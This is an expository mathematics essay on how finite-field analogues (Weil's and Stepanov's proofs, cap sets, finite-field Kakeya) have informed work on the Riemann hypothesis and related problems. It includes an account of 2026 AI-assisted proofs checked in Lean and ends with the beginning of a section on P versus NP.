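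Zeros appear when one replaces polynomials with functions on a curve. One example is the curve y² = x³ + x + 1 over the field with five elements, where arithmetic uses remainders after division by 5. For x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 the right side is 1, 3, 1, 1, 4. The squares in this field are 0, 1 and 4, so 3 gives no value of y and each of the others gives two, which makes eight solutions. About half the nonzero elements are squares, so one expects about one y for each x, or five solutions, and the error is 3.

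For a curve over a field with q elements, let N be the number of points, including those at infinity. Weil's theorem is that

|N − (q + 1)| ≤ 2g√q,

where g is the genus, a measure of how complicated the curve is. The example has genus 1 and one point at infinity, so N = 9, and 9 differs from 6 by less than 2√5, which is about 4.47. A curve's zeta function has 2g zeros to place, and this bound, over the given field and all larger fields that contain it, amounts to placing them all on the right line.

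In *An essay on the Riemann Hypothesis*, Connes recounts that Emil Artin defined such zeta functions in his thesis, Friedrich Karl Schmidt generalized them, and Helmut Hasse proved the hypothesis for elliptic curves, which have genus 1. Weil announced a proof for all curves in 1940, in a note he sent from jail, but needed several more years to build the geometry it relied on.

The points to count are those that stay where they are when one raises both coordinates to the power q. Mathematicians call this operation Frobenius. Weil studied the surface formed by all pairs of points on the curve. The pairs (P, P) trace out a diagonal on this surface, and the pairs of a point and its image under Frobenius trace out another curve. The two meet N times. From the Riemann–Roch theorem, which relates the number of functions with prescribed poles to intersections of this kind, one gets

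ga² + (q + 1 − N)ab + gqb² ≥ 0

for all whole numbers a and b. An expression of this form can stay non-negative only if (q + 1 − N)² is at most 4g²q, and taking square roots gives the theorem. In the example the expression is a² − 3ab + 5b².

### Stepanov's proof

In 1969 the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a proof for many curves of the form y² = f(x) that does not use the surface. Wolfgang Schmidt and Enrico Bombieri later extended it to all curves. The proof uses the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros. This bound holds even when zeros are counted with multiplicity. For example, (x − 1)³ has a triple zero at 1, where its first and second derivatives are also zero.

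Let q be an odd prime, and let A be the number of x modulo q for which f(x) is a nonzero square. Each such x gives two solutions of y² = f(x). Stepanov wanted to build a nonzero polynomial R that vanishes to order ℓ at all A of these points, because then ℓA is at most the degree of R. Multiplying the factors (x − a)^ℓ over these points a gives such a polynomial, but its degree is exactly ℓA, so it gives no bound on A. R has to be built so that its degree can be bounded without knowing A.

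Two peculiarities of finite fields make this possible. Every x in the field satisfies x^q = x, and the derivative of x^q is qx^(q−1), which is zero because q counts as zero in the field. Stepanov used a sum of terms of two kinds,

r(x) × x^(jq) and s(x) × f(x)^((q−1)/2) × x^(jq),

with j running from 0 to J − 1 and with polynomials r and s, different for each j, of degree up to about q/2. He multiplied the whole sum by f(x)^ℓ, which absorbs the powers of f that differentiation uses up. The coefficients of r and s are still free, and there are about Jq of them.

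Differentiation leaves x^(jq) untouched. At the points to count, x^(jq) equals x^j, and f(x)^((q−1)/2) equals 1 because f(x) is a nonzero square. With these substitutions each derivative of R shrinks to a polynomial of degree only a little over q/2. Setting all its coefficients to zero takes about q/2 linear equations and makes the derivative vanish at all A points at once. Doing so for R and its first ℓ − 1 derivatives takes about ℓq/2 equations. If J is slightly more than ℓ/2, there are more free coefficients than equations, so some choice other than all zeros works. (A separate argument shows that R itself is then not zero everywhere.)

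The degree of R is about ℓq/2 plus a fixed multiple of q, say Cq. Dividing by ℓ gives

A ≤ q/2 + Cq/ℓ.

With ℓ = 1, the error term is as large as the whole field. Increasing ℓ shrinks the error, but the approximations above hold only until ℓ reaches about √q, which leaves an error of about C√q. For q near 10,000, R then vanishes to order about 100 at every point. The same argument limits the number of x for which f(x) is not a square. The two counts together include almost every x, so neither can be far below q/2.

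Mathematicians still use the method over finite fields, as in *Stepanov's method and uniform sumset estimates in arbitrary finite fields* (2026), which applies it to a problem about sums of sets.

### Why neither proof carried over

A whole number has a sort of multiplicity at a single prime. For example, 24 is divisible by 2³, so it has something like a triple zero at 2. But Stepanov used derivatives to produce multiplicity at all his points together, and whole numbers have no useful derivative. The product rule (ab)′ = a′b + ab′ with a = b = 1 gives 1′ = 2 × 1′, so 1′ = 0. Every positive whole number is a sum of ones, so its derivative would also be 0.

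Weil's proof is hard to adapt to the whole numbers for a different reason, which is that it uses the surface of pairs. For a curve over a finite field, the field's elements serve as constants, and combining two copies of the curve over those constants gives the surface. The whole numbers have no smaller system to serve as constants, and the usual algebraic way of combining two copies of them just gives the whole numbers back.

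Connes describes three lines of attack. One starts from a formula that Atle Selberg found in 1950–51 for certain curved surfaces. It closely resembles the formula linking primes to zeros of the zeta function, and Selberg's version of the zeta function satisfies the analogous hypothesis. But a minus sign in front of the oscillating terms is an obstacle to using the formula for primes. In another approach, Connes and Caterina Consani built a substitute for Weil's surface using tropical geometry, in which taking the larger of two numbers replaces adding them. They reproduced many of the ingredients of Weil's proof, but Connes did not know whether the framework would support the final Riemann–Roch step. The third approach looks for a counterpart to cohomology, which Alexander Grothendieck and Pierre Deligne used to extend Weil's theorem to shapes of higher dimension.

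These attempts all kept the structure of a known proof and tried to supply what was missing for whole numbers. They led to new mathematics but not to a proof of the hypothesis.

### August and October 2026

In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that the model tried 650 ideas without success. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It raised the proportion of zeros that provably lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but did not prove the hypothesis.

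The argument strengthens one that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973, which assumed the hypothesis to study the zeros. Claude removes this assumption in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, using an inequality that allows for zeros off the line. The result relaxes the original problem from all the zeros to some of them. It does not improve the bound on the error in counting primes, because any of the remaining zeros could have real part 0.9. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

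The list of Claude's failed attempts that Anthropic released includes δ-geometry, which gives whole numbers a substitute for derivatives, and a "theta tower", with the verdict "no escape". The theta tower looks interesting in hindsight because a chain of theta lifts turned out to be central to the November proof, but the entry is too short to show how similar the August tower was to that chain.

The next advance relaxed the problem differently, by allowing zeros off the line but keeping all of them away from real part 1. OpenAI announced on 6 October that one of its models had proved this weaker statement, called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The theorem rules out zeros with real part above 7/8, so the error in counting primes grows no faster than about x^(7/8). Mathematicians had never before proved such a bound with a fixed exponent below 1. At x = 10²⁴ the new bound is of the order of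 10²¹, against 10¹² for the full hypothesis. But Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the consequences already follow from the weaker statement.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, outlines the method. The method concerns a running total closely related to the count in Pólya's 1919 conjecture. In this total, a number with no repeated prime factor contributes 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The model embedded the total in a family of similar sums, each twisted by sixth roots of 1. It then used a theta function, an infinite sum with unusually strong symmetries, to turn the sixfold twist into a twofold one, for which number theorists already had a sharper inequality. The main manuscript is 199 pages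 long, and a human-edited companion reaches the weaker bound 11/12. Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed some of the techniques, and within two weeks they and other number theorists had worked through the proof. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) soon improved the bound.

### A new proof of the solved problem

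Alpöge's announcement came as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no ordinary paper. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's and says the old obstacle was that "multiplicity is hard to find over the integers". Alpöge and Claude got past it by combining two ideas from the finite-field case, which he calls a toy setting. One was a new proof of the theorem that Weil and Deligne had established there.

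Alpöge compressed this new proof into a footnote. Zhang (2026) wrote it out in five pages, for a more general statement, in *On an elementary proof of Weil II*. Applied to a curve y² = f(x), the proof starts by defining t(x) as 1 if f(x) is a nonzero square, −1 if it is not a square and 0 if f(x) = 0. Each x then has 1 + t(x) matching values of y, so the curve has q + M solutions, where M, the error to bound, is the sum of all the t(x). In the example over the field with five elements, M = 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

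Now take k variables at once. Multiplying out M^k gives the sum of t(x₁)t(x₂)…t(x_k) over all choices of x₁, …, x_k. Let S be the same sum over only those choices for which

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x_(k−1)x_k + (some linear terms) = 0.

Fourier analysis offers a way to impose such an equation. One attaches to each choice a wave with frequency h and adds over all q frequencies. The waves add up to q if the equation holds and cancel if it does not. Frequency 0 contributes M^k, and the other frequencies together contribute a remainder R, so

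qS = M^k + R.

R is small because neighbouring variables are linked. We evaluate the sum at one frequency by alternately multiplying by t and taking a Fourier transform, k − 1 times in all. Each transform multiplies a function's size (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by exactly √q, and multiplying by t never increases it. Adding up the frequencies gives |R| ≤ q^((k+3)/2), whereas a crude bound on M^k is q^k. Zhang points out that linking the variables in a chain is essential. Separate pairs x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … would save only about q^(k/4), which is too little.

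A bound on R alone would not bound M, since qS and M^k might both be enormous and nearly equal. But with a suitable choice of the linear terms, the geometry forces the contributions to qS and to M^k to have opposite signs. They therefore reinforce each other in R = qS − M^k, and if R is small both must be small. The last step uses larger fields as well. M is minus the sum of a fixed list of complex numbers, 2g of them if f has odd degree, and over the field with q^m elements the error is minus the sum of their m-th powers. Applying the argument over all these fields shows that each number α on the list satisfies

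|α| ≤ q^(1/2 + 3/(2k)).

For k = 3 this is |α| ≤ q, which we already knew, since the error can never exceed the number of values of x. The exponent is 0.65 for k = 10 and 0.515 for k = 100, and it approaches 1/2 as k grows, so each α has size at most √q. Adding up 2g of them gives Weil's bound, |M| ≤ 2g√q. In the example, the two numbers are (−3 ± √−11)/2, each of size exactly √5.

The steps with waves are undergraduate mathematics, though Zhang stresses that the argument about signs still needs advanced cohomology. The theorem was old and already had three proofs, so the new proof mattered because of its use of Fourier analysis. Hilbert had advised solving easier problems with concepts that can be generalized. Fourier analysis fits that advice because it has a rich counterpart for whole numbers, which Weil's surface and Stepanov's derivatives lack.

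### A chain of about √X theta lifts

That counterpart involves automorphic forms, functions with so much symmetry that their values encode arithmetic. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn an automorphic form with one group of symmetries into one with another, much as the Fourier transform uses waves to turn one function into another. According to Alpöge, the idea of linking theta lifts in a chain came from the Fourier steps of the toy proof. He had been looking for a determinant that would serve the same purpose as Stepanov's R, and once he and Claude found a version with multiplicity two, each further lift seemed likely to increase the multiplicity.

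Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude proposed about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is 1,000,000. Each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity. Stepanov's polynomial vanishes to order about √q when there are q values of x to consider, so the proposal closely matches his proof, and Alpöge remarks, "what else could it be?" By his account, he guided the work to the right setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

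*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces how the chain leads to the result. The central quantity is

G(x) = Σ Λ(n)(x/n − 1) − x ln x + (1 + γ)x,

where the sum runs over n up to x, Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of the prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, G(x) stays within about 0.046√x of ln 2π. At x = 10, for instance, G is 1.86 and ln 2π is 1.84. The theta lifts supply an upper bound, barely larger than √x, for certain combinations of such sums. The bound holds throughout windows from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes. A lower bound is unnecessary. Any zero to the right of 1/2 would leave a trace in these windows that the upper bound excludes, and because zeros come in pairs, there can be none to the left either.

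The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern, for example, how many primes end in 3 rather than 7. Its method came from the analogy with curves, but it does not deduce the original hypothesis from Weil's theorem. People had sought such a deduction for decades, and it turned out not to be necessary.

### What October contributed

OpenAI's October release contributed an idea to the proof of the full hypothesis, but the idea seems not to have come from the model's proof of the weaker hypothesis in that release. Alpöge's timeline, which ends on 16 November, begins on 6 October with an entry for a "Stepanov determinant", which Mowshowitz identifies as coming from OpenAI's announcement that day. Alpöge's note links the idea to a different argument in the release, about Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of L-functions very close to 1. He recognised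 this argument as a form of Stepanov's without multiplicity. The theorem it proved seems to have been weaker than the 7/8 bound, and so of little interest in itself.

The published accounts don't show that the 7/8 theorem itself was a step in the November proof. The last part of that proof uses the bound on G directly to exclude every zero to the right of 1/2, without first assuming that the zeros stay away from 1. Some details do hint at influence. Both proofs rely on theta functions, one entry in Alpöge's timeline mentions a sixfold structure like the one in OpenAI's proof, and Alpöge thanks Radziwiłł. A fuller history may provide firmer evidence.

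### How far people understand the proof

The proof is correct. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also reports that a second, independently written checker accepted the 1.5 million declarations behind them. The Lean community confirmed on 21 November that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in its mathematical library.

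Mathematicians are still far from understanding the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Terence Tao put the result at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only as code. Alpöge joked in his note about a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real figure as 60,000 and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary. His guess soon proved right for the code, when Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems on 25 November. At about 76,000 lines, it is more than 200 times shorter than the original code, and it passed the same kinds of check.

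People understand the two ends of the argument much better than the middle. Zhang's note makes the toy case readable for specialists, and the step from the bound on G to the zeros is fairly classical analysis, which Lean has also checked separately. The arithmetic that produces the bound is harder to understand. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of several AI models, reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, found a short derivation that needs only an average of a prime sum over the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, but it too leaves the crucial arithmetic estimate unproved. Even locating the ideas in the original code is hard. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of all the files, marks where the steps of Alpöge's timeline seem to be, in some places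 on weak evidence.

The proof seems to combine existing theories on an unusual scale rather than introduce a new one. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that in March 2026 Tao thought such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. A new connection looks like the better description, though Zador is not a mathematician and it is early to judge while the middle of the argument is still so obscure.

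Mathematicians can use the result without waiting for the method. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (Pintz, 2026) already uses the result to limit how many zeros a large class of other functions can have far from their central line.

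## Problems about whole numbers tried first over finite fields

The analogy between whole numbers and polynomials over finite fields took some eighty years to yield a proof about the primes. In additive combinatorics, which studies the patterns that addition creates in sets of numbers, researchers routinely move problems to a finite field. Ben Green argued for this technique in a 2005 survey, *Finite field models in arithmetic combinatorics*. Julia Wolf reviewed it in 2015, as did Peluse (2023) in *Finite field models in arithmetic combinatorics – twenty years on*. For one problem that Green and Peluse both discuss at length, several methods now work both over finite fields and for whole numbers, but the method that gives the strongest bound over finite fields does not work for whole numbers.

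### Three evenly spaced numbers

In 1936 Paul Erdős and Pál Turán asked how many of the whole numbers from 1 to N one can choose so that no three are evenly spaced, as 5, 8 and 11 are. From 1 to 9 one can choose five, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9. Klaus Roth proved in 1953 that the chosen share must shrink to zero as N grows. Mathematicians have been trying since then to find out how fast it shrinks.

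The finite-field version replaces the numbers with vectors, here lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2. Adding two vectors means adding their matching entries and keeping the remainders after division by 3. There are 3ⁿ vectors, so 3ⁿ takes the place of N. The vectors 012, 120 and 201 are evenly spaced, because adding 111 to each gives the next (2 + 1 becomes 0). A set with no three evenly spaced vectors is a cap set. For n = 2, four of the nine vectors, 00, 01, 10 and 11, form a cap set. The largest cap sets for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6 have 9, 20, 45 and 112 vectors, out of 27, 81, 243 and 729.

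Vectors are easier because they have subspaces, which are subsets closed under addition. The vectors whose first entry is 0 make up a third of the whole, and restricting the problem to them gives the same problem with n − 1 entries. The same is true of the solutions to any other linear equation, such as x₁ + x₂ = 0. Adding more equations gives smaller subspaces, each a third of the size of the last, so the problem has a copy at every scale. No finite set of whole numbers except {0} is closed under addition.

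Roy Meshulam adapted Roth's proof to vectors, and Green uses this version to show how subspaces help. Suppose a set A contains a share α of the vectors. If A spreads almost evenly over the three possible values of every linear expression, Fourier analysis shows that it contains about as many evenly spaced triples as a random set of the same size. If not, some linear equation picks out a third of the space where A's share is at least α + α²/4. We then restrict the problem to that third and start again. The share can't exceed 1, so the process stops after on the order of 1/α steps. Each step uses up one of the n dimensions. A cap set therefore has a share of at most a fixed multiple of 1/n, because with a larger share the process would find an evenly spaced triple before running out of dimensions.

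For whole numbers, Roth had to restrict the problem at each step to a progression, such as every seventh number in some interval, whose length was only about the square root of the previous length. This halves log N, whereas a step among vectors subtracts only a constant. The numbers therefore run out after about log log N steps, and Roth's bound was N/log log N, compared with N/log N for vectors.

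### Subspaces that are nearly closed

Jean Bourgain found a way to narrow this gap by replacing subspaces with Bohr sets, which Green describes as "approximate linear algebra". A Bohr set consists of the whole numbers whose products with a few chosen real numbers all lie close to whole numbers. For example, the whole numbers x for which x√2 is within 0.1 of a whole number form a Bohr set. It contains 5 and 12, since 5√2 ≈ 7.07 and 12√2 ≈ 16.97, and it also contains their sum, 17. But it doesn't contain 5 + 5 = 10, since 10√2 ≈ 14.14. Sums of members may fall slightly outside the set, and the proof has to control these errors.

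This replacement became the field's standard transfer argument. Michael Bateman and Nets Katz improved the bound for cap sets from 3ⁿ/n to 3ⁿ/n^(1+c), for some small positive c. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask then adapted Bateman and Katz's already complicated proof to whole numbers and obtained the bound N/(log N)^(1+c). This settled the first case of Erdős's conjecture that a set of whole numbers contains arbitrarily long progressions if the sum of its reciprocals is infinite.

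In his survey, Green had conjectured a much stronger bound for vectors, that cap sets have at most (3 − δ)ⁿ members for some fixed δ > 0. He also expected any method that made progress on this to help with whole numbers. Bateman and Katz's work did help, but the method that finally proved his conjecture did not.

### A proof by counting exponents

In 2016 Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach found a new way of using polynomials on a similar problem with entries modulo 4. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt used it to show that a cap set has at most about 2.756ⁿ members. Peluse gives the proof in a form due to Terence Tao. Modulo 3, the expression 1 − w² equals 1 when w is 0, and 0 when w is 1 or 2. So the product

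(1 − (x₁ + y₁ + z₁)²)(1 − (x₂ + y₂ + z₂)²) … (1 − (x_n + y_n + z_n)²)

equals 1 when x + y + z = 0 and 0 otherwise. Three vectors add up to zero exactly when they are evenly spaced or all equal. If x, y and z come from a cap set A, the product is therefore 1 when x = y = z and 0 in every other case. It works like a three-dimensional table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Multiplying out gives terms of degree at most 2n. In each term, at least one of the three vectors contributes degree 2n/3 or less. Grouping the terms by that low-degree part expresses the table as a sum of at most 3M simple pieces, where M is the number of ways to choose n exponents from 0, 1 and 2 with a sum of at most 2n/3. By a lemma from linear algebra, a diagonal table with |A| ones requires at least |A| such pieces, so A has at most 3M members. Exponents chosen at random add up to about n, and the fraction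 of choices with a sum of at most 2n/3 shrinks exponentially as n grows. For n = 6, M is 168, so A contains at most 504 of the 729 vectors.

With N = 3ⁿ, the Ellenberg–Gijswijt bound is about N^0.923. The matching claim for whole numbers would be that, for some fixed c below 1 and all large N, any set of numbers from 1 to N with no three evenly spaced members has at most N^c members.

### Behrend's spheres

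Felix Behrend had shown in 1946 that this claim is false. He chose points on a sphere, because the midpoint of two such points always lies inside it. The numbers 12, 21, 102, 120, 201 and 210 illustrate the idea. Written with three digits, each contains 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so the squares of its digits add up to 5 and, as points in space, all six lie on one sphere. Adding two of the numbers never involves a carry, so their average corresponds to the midpoint of their points, which lies inside the sphere. No three of the six numbers are therefore evenly spaced. For example, the average of 12 and 210 is 111, and the squares of its digits add up to only 3.

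The general construction uses k-digit numbers in base 2m whose digits all lie between 0 and m − 1. There are m^k such numbers and at most km² possible sums of squared digits, so some sphere contains at least m^(k−2)/k of the points. If m = 2^(k−1) and N = (2m)^k = 2^(k²), these points make up at least 4/(k × 8^k) of the numbers below N. With k = 100, N is 2^10,000 and the set has more than 2^9,695 members, while N^0.923 is 2^9,230. As N grows, the set's share of the numbers below N shrinks like 1/exp(C√(log N)) for a constant C, which is slower than any negative power of N.

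Green had pointed out that Behrend's construction depends on convexity and seems to have no analogue among vectors over a finite field. For example, if we read the digits of the six numbers as vectors modulo 3, then 012, 120 and 201 are evenly spaced, as we saw above. Once the entries wrap round, the midpoint of two points on a sphere need not lie inside it.

Behrend's sets rule out the same bound for whole numbers. The polynomial method might still have given a weaker one, but Raghavan (2026), in *Improved Bounds for 3-Progressions*, writes that it "has no known analogue" there. The most obvious adaptation is to reduce the whole numbers modulo a prime p, which gives vectors with a single entry. The polynomial 1 − (x + z − 2y)^(p−1) detects evenly spaced triples and has degree p − 1. In each term, at least one variable has an exponent of at most (p − 1)/3, which leaves about p/3 possibilities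 for each of the three variables. The resulting bound is about p, the size of the whole set. The proof works for vectors because the exponents average out over many entries, and a number modulo p has only one.

### A method that works in both settings

*Strong Bounds for 3-Progressions* (2023), by Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka, proved a far better bound for whole numbers than any earlier one. Like Roth, Kelley and Meka repeatedly restrict the problem to a part where A has a larger share, but the share grows much more each time. If A contains no evenly spaced triple, some differences between its members occur more often than they would by chance. A step called sifting finds two further sets that are not too sparse, and nearly all the differences between them are of this popular kind. A smoothing lemma by Croot and Sisask then gives a subspace (for whole numbers, a Bohr set), and A has a larger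 share of some shifted copy of it.

In Raghavan's version for vectors, each restriction multiplies the share by at least 33/32. A set with a share of one in a million can go through at most about 450 restrictions before its share passes 1, whereas Roth's gain of α²/4 allows millions. Each restriction uses up on the order of (log 1/α)⁴ dimensions, more than Roth's, but the argument uses only about log 1/α restrictions. The total is of order (log 1/α)⁵ dimensions, which gives a bound of N/exp(c(log N)^(1/5)).

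For whole numbers, the Bohr sets also shrink in width at each restriction, which slightly weakens the bound. Kelley and Meka's exponent was 1/12. Bloom and Sisask raised it to 1/9 in *An improvement to the Kelley-Meka bounds on three-term arithmetic progressions* (2023), and Raghavan reached roughly 1/6 in March 2026. In the table, c and C are positive constants that may differ between entries.

| | Vectors over three elements, N = 3ⁿ | Whole numbers from 1 to N |
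|---|---|---|
| Roth's method | N/log N | N/log log N |
| Bateman and Katz's method | N/(log N)^(1+c) | N/(log N)^(1+c) |
| Kelley and Meka's method, after Raghavan | N/exp(c(log N)^(1/5)) | about N/exp((log N)^(1/6)) |
| Polynomial method | N^0.923 | no known counterpart |
| Largest sets known | N^0.730 | N/exp(C(log N)^(1/2)) |

Peluse writes that there are tools for translating "sufficiently robust" proofs from vectors to whole numbers. The table suggests a way to judge whether a proof is robust, which is to list the finite-field features it uses and check whether the whole numbers have them, at least approximately. Subspaces pass this test because Bohr sets can replace them, but the many separate vector entries that the polynomial proof needs have no such replacement. A construction like Behrend's gives a quicker check, because if it violates a bound in the whole numbers, any finite-field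 proof of that bound must use something the whole numbers lack.

Further work on the finite-field version may still help with whole numbers. Raghavan's exponents are 1/5 for vectors and 1/6 for whole numbers, so their reciprocals differ by one. If that difference persisted, matching Behrend's exponent of 1/2 for whole numbers would require an exponent of 1 for vectors. This would mean proving a bound of the Ellenberg–Gijswijt kind again, but by a method that works with Bohr sets. Raghavan does not know whether this is possible. Like the new proof of Weil's theorem, such a proof would be useful mainly for its method.

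### What else the cap sets led to

The upper bound for cap sets has not changed since Ellenberg and Gijswijt, but the lower bound has risen. Joining every vector in one cap set to every vector in another gives a larger cap set whose vectors have more entries. Starting from the set of 112 vectors, this produces cap sets of about 2.196ⁿ members. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) showed that no single cap set gives the best possible growth rate in this way. In November, *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) raised the known rate to 2.2292, still well below the upper bound of 2.7552. Another paper that month, *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (2026), increased the size of the largest known cap set for n = 11 from 5,504 to 5,744.

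The polynomial method has also helped with a problem besides the one Green had in mind. A sunflower is a group of sets in which every two have the same overlap. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in the 1970s that a family of subsets of {1, …, n} without a sunflower of k sets has at most cⁿ members, for some c < 2 that depends only on k. The case k = 3 follows from the cap-set work through a reduction by Noga Alon, Amir Shpilka and Christopher Umans. *Proof of the Erdős-Szemerédi sunflower conjecture* (Bucić, He and Lee, October 2026) proves the conjecture for every k.

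### Needles over a finite field

Mathematicians also tried this approach on the Kakeya problem, which comes from geometry. In 1917 Sōichi Kakeya asked for the smallest area in which a needle of length 1 can turn through a full circle. Abram Besicovitch showed that the area can be as small as one likes. He also constructed sets of area zero that contain a segment of length 1 in every direction.

A needle of thickness δ needs more room. In the plane, the area it needs shrinks only like 1/log(1/δ) as the needle gets thinner. In *Rotating needles in space*, Tao (2026) gives the example of a needle 10⁻¹⁰⁰ thick, which still needs an area of about 1/100. The Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions is that thin tubes pointing in every direction fill a volume that shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of their thickness δ.

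In 1999 Thomas Wolff proposed a version of the Kakeya problem over a field with q elements. In this version, a Kakeya set is a set of vectors with n entries from the field that contains a complete line in every direction. Wolff asked whether every such set must contain at least some positive share of all qⁿ vectors that depends only on n. For general n, the best lower bound on the set's size before 2008 was about q^(4n/7).

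Dvir's *On the size of Kakeya sets in finite fields* (2008) answered the question with a proof of about a page. His first version gave a lower bound of order q^(n−1), and Alon and Tao then pointed out a change that raises it to order qⁿ. Suppose a Kakeya set K has fewer than qⁿ/n! points. A polynomial in n variables of degree at most q − 1 has more than qⁿ/n! coefficients, so some nonzero polynomial P of this kind vanishes on all of K. Let d be the degree of P. For every direction y, K contains a line of points b + ay, where a runs through the field. Along this line P is a polynomial in a of degree below q with q zeros, so all its coefficients are zero. The coefficient of a^d is the top-degree part of P evaluated at y, so that part vanishes at every y, which is impossible for a nonzero polynomial of degree below q. So a Kakeya set has at least qⁿ/n! points, which in three dimensions is a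 sixth of the space.

The matching claim in real space is false, because Besicovitch's sets have zero volume. The proof also uses exact features of finite fields, where a line has exactly q points and two different lines meet in at most one. In real space, two tubes at a small angle overlap along a considerable length, and Besicovitch's construction combines small, medium and large angles to produce its overlaps. Dvir wrote that the motivation for the finite-field problem was to understand the real one better, but his proof does not deal with this range of angles.

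### What the proof in real space used

Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya set conjecture in three dimensions. *Volume estimates for unions of convex sets, and the Kakeya set conjecture* (2025) completes their proof, which takes up three papers and more than 300 pages. They began with a special case, in which tubes that point in similar directions also lie close together. Their proof of this case roughly follows a plan that Katz and Tao had published in 2014. Wang and Zahl then found a way to reduce the general case to the special one, which the plan had lacked.

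The reduction repeatedly zooms in on small regions, where many of the tubes may point in nearly the same direction, so the proof can no longer assume that their directions are well separated. Sogge (2026) explains in *The Work of Hong Wang* that Wang and Zahl therefore proved a more ambitious theorem. It assumes only that the tubes do not crowd too densely into any convex region, or that such crowding is no worse than in the whole ball. These conditions suit proofs that move between scales, which makes the theorem another instance of the inventor's paradox.

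The more ambitious theorem would be false over the complex numbers. Katz, Izabella Łaba and Tao had found a set in three-dimensional complex space that contains as many lines as a Kakeya set, without crowding, but is much too small. It exists because the complex numbers have a subfield of half their dimension, the real numbers. Zahl (2025), in *A Survey of the Kakeya conjecture, 2000-2025*, calls such sets near misses and compares them to the barriers of complexity theory. A proof technique that can't distinguish a near miss from an actual Kakeya set can't prove the conjecture. Wang and Zahl distinguished the two using recent theorems about projections, which rely on the real numbers having no subfield of intermediate dimension.

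Dvir's proof works over every finite field, including those with p² elements, which have a subfield of half the dimension. So it does not use the property that was decisive in real space. Tao's account of how the real-space proof was reached does not mention Dvir's theorem, and Zahl's survey sets the finite-field problem aside from the start. Zahl describes a 2017 result of his and Katz's as loosely parallel to a finite-field argument by Bourgain, Katz and Tao, but adds that its ideas played no substantial role in the final proof.

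Polynomials did help with a related problem in real space. *Discrete analogues of Kakeya problems* (2013) recounts that Larry Guth used algebraic techniques to prove a multilinear version of the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions. According to Zahl, this theorem implies that whenever tubes in three dimensions overlap heavily, most of those through a typical point lie close to a single plane. Katz and Tao had based their plan on this property and others.

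## P versus NP and the easier versions that were solved

Complexity theory, the field from which Zahl took his comparison, studies how much work it takes to solve problems. Its central question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most researchers think not, and for more than forty years they have been proving that weaker kinds of computation cannot solve certain problems quickly. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic version that many researchers saw as a precursor to the original. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now thinks a proof of the original is near, but his colleague Lance Fortnow does not expect to live to see one.

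### Cliques and circuits

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow explains P versus NP with the task of finding a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning a group who are all friends with each other. A computer can quickly check a proposed clique by looking up all 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

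P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means at most about n^k steps for inputs of size n and some fixed k. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Tens of thousands of NP problems, including clique and colouring a map with three colours, are equivalent in Pólya's sense, since a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give polynomial-time methods for all. Proving that clique has no such method would be enough to prove P ≠ NP.

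Researchers often replace programs with circuits, which are easier to analyse. A circuit passes n bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input. Any program that takes T steps can be unrolled into a circuit with not many more than T gates. So if clique needs circuits larger than every polynomial, then P ≠ NP. This claim is stronger than P ≠ NP, because it also rules out solving clique with an unrelated polynomial-size circuit for each input length.

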